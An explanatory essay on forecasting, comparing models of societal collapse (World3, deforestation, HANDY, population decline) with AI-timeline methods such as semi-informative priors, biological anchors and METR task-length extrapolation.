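In a statement from the University of Exeter, Marten Scheffer said that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier states. He and his co-authors suggest environmental damage, growing inequality, rising complexity and institutions that enrich a few at the expense of the rest as possible causes. Their data show when states ended, but not which of these causes was responsible. Historians haven't agreed on the causes either. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) cites a count of about 210 theories for the fall of Rome alone. If we don't know why earlier states failed, it is hard to tell whether the same causes are present today.

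Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on Scheffer's team, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on the internal state of the society they strike. If so, the number of past disasters is a poor guide to future collapses. Estimating risk from a society's age is also difficult, because it is unclear how old the present world economy is. Its risk of collapse is still rising if it began in 1945, but has already levelled off if it began with the industrial revolution.

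The connections between modern economies are the largest difference from the past. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) points out that trouble in one country can now set off trouble in the next, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. But trade also lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from one with a good harvest, and copies of most technical knowledge exist on several continents. We can't tell from the lifespans of pre-modern states which effect is larger, because none of those states belonged to an economy like today's.

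Past societies often recovered. The Pueblo societies of the American south-west, which grew maize and built very large buildings, went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, the population, the maize harvest and the towns shrank while violence rose, and after the first three crises they grew back. The BBC article says that shortly before each collapse, populations there and among the first farmers of Europe recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. Slower recovery might one day serve as a warning sign, although the evidence comes from only two groups of early farmers.

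Other recoveries took far longer. Greeks stopped writing when the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, and did not start again for about four centuries. A loss on that scale today would easily be a halting collapse, even though the descendants of the Greek survivors eventually did very well. Penguin, the publisher of Kemp's book, summarises his view by saying that a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". "Global" and "swift" follow fairly naturally from how connected the world is. "Irreversible" goes beyond the historical record, since every region that once lost its states has states now. But those regions only had to rebuild farming, trade and government, and nobody has ever had to rebuild a chip industry from a farming economy.

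### The survival of the species

Humanity's survival so far provides a much longer record for one extreme outcome, extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes, including unidentified ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is *e* to the power −μ*t*. Then they asked which rates would make survival to the present implausibly unlikely.

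Fossils show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000, they would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the true rate is likely to be below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000. These figures are upper bounds, and the same record is just as compatible with a yearly risk of one in a billion.

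Evidence from other species is consistent with this. The highest cited extinction rate for mammals is about one extinction per species every 560,000 years. Human species and their close relatives lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

An extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to less than 0.1% over the next 75 years. The risk of collapse could be much higher, because collapse takes a much smaller disaster than extinction. One recent estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years on average, which gives a chance of about 0.4% in the next 75. Humanity survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived through it, but they were foragers and did not depend on a power grid.

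The bound also applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most conservative upper bound.

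One objection to any argument from survival is that people can only look back on histories in which their ancestors survived. If a species takes a long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long past behind them, however dangerous that past was. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. Humanity might therefore have survived this long only by luck.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by adding a step to their model, the point at which humans become able to study their own past. If that step has the same chance of happening each year, the bias is small. Even when the expected wait is billions of years, the ceilings on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, because at a high rate the slower lineages would have died out before they developed science. Suppose the wait for science averaged a million years and the risk of extinction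 was one in 1,000 a year. The few lineages that reached science would typically have done so in about 1,000 years, so their scientists would see a short past. Present-day scientists see a long one, which is still evidence against a high rate.

The bias becomes severe if science needs a fixed minimum time τ. The likelihood of a rate μ is then

$$e^{-\mu (t-\tau)}$$

so that only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, the record would shrink to 5,000. The authors find so rigid a timetable implausible. With an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years, they put the chance of ever reaching science at one in 200 million (*e* to the power −20 is in fact nearer one in 500 million). Anyone who accepts that much luck should also give at least that much chance to science arriving early. Archaeology gives some support for variable timing: art and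 advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they were widespread in Europe and western Asia.

On this approach, all 80 years since the first nuclear weapons count as evidence, because people able to study the record were already alive in 1945. A stricter version of the objection conditions on somebody being alive *today* to make the estimate. Survival until today is then certain whatever the risk was, so the years without a catastrophe are no evidence about the risk of extinction. They are still some evidence about the risk of collapses that leave survivors, since the survivors could look back on those.

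### Past research efforts and machine intelligence

Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's rule of succession to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a meeting at Dartmouth College, and who hears each year how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance in 2020 that it will be built by the end of 2036.

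Davidson rejected that figure because the rule's starting probability is too high here as well. It gives a 91% chance of success within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, falling to 83% for two years and rising to 99% for one month.

His own method, which he calls a semi-informative prior, keeps Laplace's reasoning but lets the forecaster choose the starting assumptions. The most important is the first-trial probability, written here as 1/*N*, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Another is the number of "virtual successes", *v*, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

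$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson preferred a *v* between 0.5 and 1. If a forecaster starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures, a *v* of 1 lowers the estimate to 1 in 200, which seemed reasonable to him. A *v* of 10 would lower it only to 1 in 110, and a *v* of 0.1 would cut it to 1 in 1,100. When *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

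$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

To choose *N*, he looked at several groups of past projects and events.

| Reference class | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
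| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The first class rests on eleven successful efforts with a median duration of 75 years. The list leaves out failed efforts, so he allowed for them in the cautious estimate. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the weakest analogy. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Putting 300 into the formula gives 16/379, or a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

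The start date matters less here than it did for collapse. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the estimate is 4.8% counting from 2000 and 2.3% counting from 1650, when philosophers were beginning to describe reasoning in symbols. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.22%, but only if all years are weighted equally. When Davidson weighted them by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period since 5000 BC was equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

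The definition of a trial makes more difference. A calendar year is the simplest choice, but research fields grow at different speeds. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system. He expected both to grow quickly, so many more trials would occur before 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
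|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his final estimate, he gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then lowered the weight of the versions under which AGI before 2020 had been most likely. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More extreme inputs gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. The 1% comes mainly from the starting probability of 1 in 1,000, which 64 years of failure barely lower.

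A commenter on a 2022 explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, argued that no clear-cut first trial exists, that it could have no sensible probability, and that the method is therefore "useless". Davidson's report partly answers this objection. The trials are a device for spreading belief over the total effort that AGI might need, and a forecaster can set *N* by asking a more natural question, such as how likely success is within a century. (A first-year chance of 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance within a century.) Davidson also tried a version in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, which makes success in the 1950s very unlikely. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. The exact shape of the model therefore matters little, but the 25% is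 still a guess.

Another commenter, under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, used observer selection to argue for earlier dates. The number of people who wonder when AI will arrive is growing. If it grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of these people will live within the last doubling, so someone wondering now is probably near the end. But a collapse or a loss of interest in the subject could also end the growth, so at most the argument suggests that something will change soon.

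Davidson's numbers are now out of date. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It had not arrived, at least by his demanding definition. Counting only calendar years, the figure today would be 10/379, or 2.6%. Yet over the same years AI systems became expert at programming and mathematics. The framework leaves out such progress because the only result it records is whether AGI exists. In 2021 he listed this as a weakness and thought it made the near-term figures too high, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. It now makes them too low. Some of the inputs are also outdated. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run before 2036 would use $100 million of computing, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

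The formula is still useful for collapse, where no comparable progress can be observed. Suppose the chance of a global collapse in the first year of the count was 1 in 1,000, instead of Laplace's 1 in 2. The chance over the next 75 years is then 6.5% counting from the first nuclear weapons, 5.7% from the industrial revolution and 1.2% from the first states. The start date matters much less than before, but the first-year chance matters a great deal. If it was 1 in 100, the same three figures are 30%, 18% and 1.4%. Davidson could base his guess at the first-year chance on a list of completed research projects, but there is no such list of world economies that have ended.

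## Models of economic and ecological decline

Forecasters have no past collapses of a world economy to count, but they can try to simulate one. The modeller specifies how population, production and resources affect one another, and a computer calculates how they change over time. The best-known attempt is World3, which Donella Meadows (1972) and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the long-run effects of growth. Their book, *The Limits to Growth*, became a bestseller, and researchers still run updated versions of the model.

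### How World3 produces a decline

World3 simulates five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Population and industrial capital feed their own growth, because more people have more children and more factories make more machines. The other three limit growth. If food per person falls, the death rate rises. Pollution shortens lives and lowers harvests, and industry uses up resources with every unit it produces.

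Companies mine the best deposits first, so a shrinking stock ties up a growing share of capital in extraction. A stripped-down version of this loop shows why decline starts long before anything runs out. Let *f* be the share of capital that extraction takes, *i* the share of the remaining output that goes into new capital, *v* the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, and *L* the life of a machine in years. Then

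$$\text{growth rate of capital} = \frac{i\,(1-f)}{v} - \frac{1}{L}$$

Suppose *i* is 30%, *v* is 3 and machines last 14 years. When extraction takes 5% of capital, the capital stock grows by 2.4% a year. Above 29%, new machines no longer replace worn-out ones and the stock shrinks, even if plenty of ore remains in the ground. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, and hospitals get less money, so population falls too.

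Delays turn a slowdown into an overshoot. Meadows and her colleagues illustrate this with the insecticide DDT, which takes years to pass from fields through the sea into fish. In their simulation, farmers start using less DDT in 1970 and stop entirely in 2000. The level in fish still rises for more than ten years and does not return to its 1970 value until 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before acting will therefore see the harm get worse for some time. Birth rates also respond slowly, because families in the model take a generation or two to adjust to greater wealth.

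Extra resources buy surprisingly little time. If a stock would last *S* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *g*, it lasts

$$\frac{\ln(1+gS)}{g} \text{ years}$$

If use of a resource grows 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 60, and a 500-year supply lasts about 76. In one run in *The Limits to Growth*, holding population constant after 1975 does not prevent decline, because industry keeps growing until it has depleted its resources and suddenly collapses.

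Bardi and colleagues built much smaller models to show how an economy can decline faster than it grew. In these models, an economy that depends on one finite resource grows and shrinks along a symmetrical curve. When they added a bureaucracy and pollution, both of which drain the economy as the resource runs out, the decline was usually faster than the growth. They did not fit these models to any real society.

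Meadows and her colleagues attached no probabilities to their runs of World3. They compared their work to predicting the path of a thrown ball. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where and when it lands takes far more information. They wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and showed only tendencies. World3 has one population, one generalised resource and one class of pollutant, with no countries, wars or prices. Economists, including Robert Solow, objected most to the missing prices. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives firms a reason to use less of it or find a substitute.

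### What fifty years of data can show

Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the model with data on ten variables. Her main measure of error was the normalised root mean square difference, which is the typical gap between the model's values *m* and the data *d*, divided by the average of the data:

$$\text{NRMSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (m_t-d_t)^2}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum d_t}$$

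She accepted an error of up to 20%. She also compared the latest values, allowing the same error, and the latest five-year changes, allowing an error of 50%. Then she counted how often each scenario came closest, giving each tied scenario a point.

| Scenario | Assumption | How growth ends | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends | Collapse from depleted resources | 4 |
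| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | The same, with exceptional technical progress | Decline from the cost of technology, no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, with limits on family size and industry | Levels off | 3 |

Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner, which used the 1972 version, had favoured the business-as-usual scenario. In Herrington's comparison, growth ends within a decade or so of 2020 in both leading scenarios, but only one has a collapse. The counts are not odds, because two scenarios that fit equally well both get a point, and a variable such as human welfare overlaps with several others.

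All four scenarios stayed close to most of the data because they hardly differ before 2020. They share their equations and much of their history, and a limit has little effect until growth approaches it. In the formula for capital, *f* may be near 5% whether a tenth or a third of the resource is gone. The resource data are even less useful for telling the scenarios apart. Herrington measured what remains as a fraction of the stock in 1900, and on that scale the two business-as-usual scenarios follow the same curve, even though they differ only in the assumed size of that stock. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who had recalibrated the model earlier, also noted that its assumptions about resources and persistent pollution, the two quantities that cause the collapses, are hard to check against data.

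Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match eight data series. The weighted error fell from 0.332 under business as usual to 0.272. In the recalibrated model, industry and food peak and then collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources are depleted. Before recalibration, business as usual fitted slightly better by their measure than the version with doubled resources, the reverse of Herrington's ranking.

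With 35 parameters to adjust and eight data series to match, a computer can lower the error by choosing values that make no sense, which makes the better fit less impressive. In the recalibrated model, the labour force is 102% of the working-age population, and developing urban and industrial land takes about six months instead of ten years. The recalibration also increased the errors for food, resources and human welfare.

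Berndt Warm, in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), reran the recalibrated model and found that it predicted a sharp fall in industrial output by 2025, which did not happen. He attributes the error to economic data distorted by the pandemic. He raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes so that the model's industrial output matched world motor vehicle production, and this moved the peak to about the present. Three resource estimates fit the vehicle data about equally well, and he expects that only production in 2026–2028 will show which is best. By his account, the business-as-usual scenario put the industrial peak at around 2010 in the 1972 book and around 2018 in the technical report that followed. Because the predicted peak moves when the resource estimate is updated, the model is weak evidence for any particular date, though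 this doesn't show that growth can continue forever.

Even a correct date for the peak would not establish whether AI research would stop. Nebel and colleagues warn that their model is valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse, whereas World3 keeps its relationships fixed. The least reliable part of the output is therefore the depth and length of the decline, which would determine whether it halted AI research or only caused a bad decade. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (2025) added AI to the model by treating the growth of data centres as a source of pollution, but it does not address how an industrial decline would affect AI.

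### A probability from deforestation

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, do give a number. They put the chance that civilisation avoids a catastrophic collapse at less than 10% in their most optimistic estimate. Their model has two equations, one for population *N* and one for the area of forest *R*:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{\beta R}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = r'R\left(1-\frac{R}{R_c}\right) - a_0NR$$

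The population *N* grows at up to *r*, or 1% a year, and stops growing when it reaches β*R*, the number of people that a forest of area *R* can support. The forest regrows at up to *r*′, or 0.1% a year, towards its original area *R*<sub>c</sub> of 60 million square kilometres. People clear a fraction *a*₀*N* of the remaining forest each year. Bologna and Aquino set *a*₀ at 10⁻¹² from the losses between 2000 and 2012, so 7.5 billion people clear about 0.75% a year. Population rises until it meets the falling limit β*R*, a peak they call the "no-return point", and then declines.

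The forecast depends on β, the number of people each square kilometre of forest supports. The preferred value is 170, which is an estimated maximum population of 10 billion divided by the original area of forest. At that value, the 40 million square kilometres left in 2000 could support only 6.8 billion people. Starting from 6 billion in 2000, the equations have population peaking at about 6.1 billion in 2022. The actual population in 2022 was 8 billion and still growing, so the preferred version has already failed. The optimistic version sets β at 700, a value fitted to past population growth, and puts the peak around 2130.

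A simulated civilisation succeeds if it reaches the "Dyson limit" before the peak. At this limit, it uses energy as fast as the Sun emits it, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 40 trillion times the paper's figure for present use. Energy use alternates at random between growth and stagnation. While it grows, it doubles every two years, a rate taken from Moore's law for computer chips. Bologna and Aquino ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. Fewer than 10% succeeded with β at 700, and none did with β at 170 at that rate of growth.

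The 10% is therefore the chance of capturing the whole output of the Sun within about a century. The simulation cannot represent a civilisation that avoids collapse by ending deforestation and living comfortably on solar panels. Its definition of success is far too strict. It also assumes far too much growth in energy use, which has lately risen by only one or two per cent a year worldwide. The first error lowers the estimated chance of success and the second raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

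Chance also plays a very small part in the simulation. As the paper describes it, growth periods last four years on average and pauses last one. Reaching the Dyson limit then takes about 113 years, give or take seven. Nearly all runs fail if the deadline is 95 years away and succeed if it is 130 years away. The percentage reflects only the random timing of recessions, because the simulation treats the rate of deforestation and everything else as known exactly.

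Bologna and Aquino admit that constant rates are "a rough approximation", but argue that the rates are unlikely to change much in the two to four decades before the no-return point. That time span comes from the version with β at 170. The 10% comes from the optimistic version, in which deforestation has to continue unchanged for about a century. Constant deforestation may not even describe the recent past. In a 2018 satellite study that the paper cites, Song and colleagues found that global tree cover grew by about 7% between 1982 and 2016, though their measure includes plantations, which are poor substitutes for old forest.

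### Collapse and recovery over a thousand years

Blanco and colleagues simulated ten imagined futures, allowing civilisations to recover after a collapse. They ran each future 200 times, for 1,000 simulated years each, and measured the "duty cycle", the fraction of that time in which the civilisation is active. It ranged from 0.38 to 1. Civilisation never collapsed in two of the futures, avoided collapse in about two-thirds of the runs of a third, and collapsed in every run of the other seven.

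The worst performer, a low-impact rural future called "Living with the Land", shows how the model works. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for a century and restarts with a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years before it collapses again. Repeating this until year 1,000 gives about 384 active years, or a duty cycle of 0.38. If it restarted with 80% of its original resources, each later active period would last 192 years and the duty cycle would rise to about 0.70.

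Blanco and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in the seven futures that always collapse. The share of resources restored after a collapse and the rate of depletion usually mattered most. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", a high-technology future in which the annual hazard of an outside disaster mattered most. They conclude that using fewer resources may be at least as important as preventing disasters.

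The ranking is different for someone forecasting AI. Whether AI arrives before the first collapse cannot depend on how many resources recover afterwards, so only the depletion rate, the initial stock and the hazard matter. After a collapse, a forecaster would most want to know how much technology survives. The modellers found that this had a negligible effect, but only because they count a civilisation as active whenever it has any resources left, even if it is a society of farmers with no computers. Their finding about recovery therefore doesn't show how soon AI research would resume.

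### A halt without a collapse

Research could also stop because there are too few people to do it. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones starts from a standard assumption in growth theory, that living standards rise because people discover ideas. In the simplest version, the stock of ideas *A* grows at a rate proportional to the population *N*, which shrinks at a constant rate η:

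$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha N(t), \qquad N(t) = N_0e^{-\eta t}$$

Adding up the growth over all future years gives a ceiling. If *g*₀ is the present growth rate of ideas, the stock can never exceed its present size multiplied by

$$e^{\,g_0/\eta}$$

With *g*₀ at 1% and a population shrinking by 0.5% a year, ideas stop accumulating at 7.4 times their present stock. The ceiling is much lower if new ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. Jones represents this by multiplying the growth rate by *A* to the power −*b*, which changes the ceiling to

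$$\left(1+\frac{b\,g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/b}$$

Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated *b* at about 3 for the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). With that value, the stock of knowledge does not double. Living standards level off while the population dwindles, an outcome that Jones calls the "Empty Planet". People keep the knowledge and income they have, so this is not a collapse, but research still ends.

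Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has applied this reasoning to AI in essays on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He argues that falling fertility will shrink the world economy and nearly halt innovation, possibly before anyone builds human-level AI. Innovation would resume only after groups with many children, such as the Amish, had repopulated the world. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if they kept doubling every 20 years, they would need nearly three centuries to reach 8 billion.

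The timing makes this a weak reason to doubt AI in the next few decades. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected world population to keep growing until the 2080s, although some demographers expect an earlier peak. Research would also continue after the peak. In Jones's model, a population shrinking by 1% a year would eventually do as much research in total as today's population would do in 100 years. If AI requires another 30 years of research at today's level, the shrinking population would take 36 years to do it. If AI requires 90 years, it would take 230, and if AI requires 120, it would never arrive.

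AI researchers are such a small part of the population that their number can rise while the total falls. China's population began to fall in 2022, and its AI laboratories have grown since then. A country could keep moving people into research for decades, though not indefinitely.

Automation may remove the problem altogether. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that automating the production of ideas can sustain growth without a growing population. If machines do as much research as *M* people, the growth rate in the equation above becomes α(*N* + *M*). Growth then never drops below α*M*, however far *N* falls, and the ceiling disappears. If ideas get harder to find, growth slows, but there is still no ceiling.

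The reply is incomplete because, if machines do only some research tasks, the tasks left to people could become the bottleneck. Hanson's pause therefore remains possible if AI stalls well short of automating research and stays there for most of a century. Such a stall looks less likely after AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics, two of the main skills in AI research.

### From a model run to a probability

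A single run of World3 or of Jones's equations shows what follows from one set of assumptions. To get a probability, a forecaster must replace each uncertain input with a probability distribution over its plausible values and run the model many times. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) adds random shocks to HANDY, a small model of how pre-industrial societies use up nature, and counts collapses over 1,000 runs. At the two lowest rates of depletion no run collapsed, while at the two highest more than 40% and more than 60% did within 1,000 years. Each figure is a probability *given* a rate of depletion, so combining them into an overall probability of collapse would require a distribution over that rate.

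The distributions also have to be wide enough. Blanco and colleagues varied resource stocks and depletion rates by about 5% around assumed values, and kept the hazard fixed. In World3, raising the resource stock by 19%, from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, moved the peak. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), defenders of World3 also argue that most of its runs end in collapse even under varying assumptions. This is some evidence that the pattern is robust within the model, but the share of runs that end in collapse can't be treated as a frequency, because the modellers chose which assumptions to try.

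The forecaster must also weigh the model against its rivals. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is the credence in model *k*, the weights add up to 1, and θ stands for a model's uncertain inputs, then

$$P(\text{collapse}) = \sum_k w_k \int P(\text{collapse} \mid \theta, k)\; p(\theta \mid k)\, d\theta$$

If a model like World3, with suitable distributions, gave a 60% chance of collapse by 2100, and a model in which prices prompt substitution gave 2%, a forecaster who put 10% of the weight on the first model and the rest on the second would get 7.8%. Putting 30% on the first would give 19.4%. Past data help little in choosing the weights, because rival accounts of the limits fit the years before the turning point about equally well. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), a deliberately minimal model of planetary limits, does not even settle whether resources or the capacity to absorb waste would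 fail first. Forecasters therefore have to set the weights largely by judgement, and leave some for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong.

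## Models of computing power and task length

Forecasters of machine intelligence also extrapolate trends, but they watch a quantity grow and ask when it will be large enough. They choose something measurable, such as the computing power available for training AI systems, and estimate how much of it machine intelligence requires. If *C*(*t*) is the amount available in year *t* and *R* is the requirement, then

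$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = P\big(R \le C(t)\big)$$

Nobody knows *R*, so the forecaster spreads credence over a range of values. The probability of arrival by a given year is the total credence on the values that *C* has passed by then. Uncertainty about how fast *C* will grow spreads the dates out further. Davidson's semi-informative priors record only success or failure, whereas this kind of model can also include partial progress.

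### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known early forecast of this type in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, and used the human brain to estimate how much computation the training would take. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10¹⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) per second were probably enough to match a brain. A person takes about a billion seconds to grow up and learn a profession, and a machine running at that speed for that long would perform about 10²⁴ operations. Training a machine might take far more, because evolution gave the brain a good design before it learned anything. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total.

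Between those extremes she placed four other anchors, and she gave each one a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
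| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in our ancestry | 10% |
| None of these | An even larger requirement | 10% |

If feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive, training needs a thousand times more computation. When a network predicts the next word, feedback arrives quickly, but someone running a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

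Cotra then forecast how much computation people could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and she expected the price to halve every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the number of operations required every two or three years. By 2050, spending would be at its limit of about $500 billion, a dollar would buy roughly 4,000 times as many operations as in 2020, and better algorithms would have cut the number required by a similar factor. The largest training run would then be equivalent to about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Cotra put roughly half her probability on requirements below that level, so her median date was about 2050.

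In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. One reason was that she had adopted a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research, because she thought this would soon lead to everything else. She had also come to think that training on tasks with quick feedback might be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound because brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and arrived at a date of about 2010. Cotra's range covers 17 powers of ten, which allows for much of this criticism. But the biological comparisons narrow so wide a range very little, and the median depends mostly on the weights, which are judgements. AI systems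 have since become expert at programming and mathematics with far less than 10³⁶ operations, even allowing for better algorithms, so her weights on the upper anchors now look too high.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI systems can do, instead of what goes into them. The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the task gets longer:

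$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, the system's *50% time horizon*. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the system typically finishes several times faster than a person. Horizons at higher reliability are shorter. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of *h* and the 90% horizon a ninth.

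Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) revised its measurements, enlarging the set from 170 to 228 tasks and shortening the estimated long-run doubling time slightly, to 196 days. Measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable because the set had too few long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

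To get a date, a forecaster also has to decide what horizon would be enough. If the horizon is now *h*, the requirement is *H* and the doubling time is *d*, then

$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. It uses the new and older doubling times, and two required horizons that people might reasonably choose.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
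|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

The dates span nearly five years, although every cell uses the same starting point and assumes steady exponential growth. A forecaster who considers the two requirements equally likely, and the two doubling times equally likely, should put 25% on each cell. That gives a 25% chance by September 2027, 50% by June 2028 and 75% by September 2029. Someone who puts 80% on the ten-year requirement gets only 20% by June 2028 and a median of September 2029. Larger models apply the same method to thousands of random draws from continuous ranges. This small model reaches 100% in 2032, which is unreasonably certain. It should also assign some probability to the trend slowing down and some to no horizon being enough.

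Measurement errors matter less than these choices. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or four months at the faster rate. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

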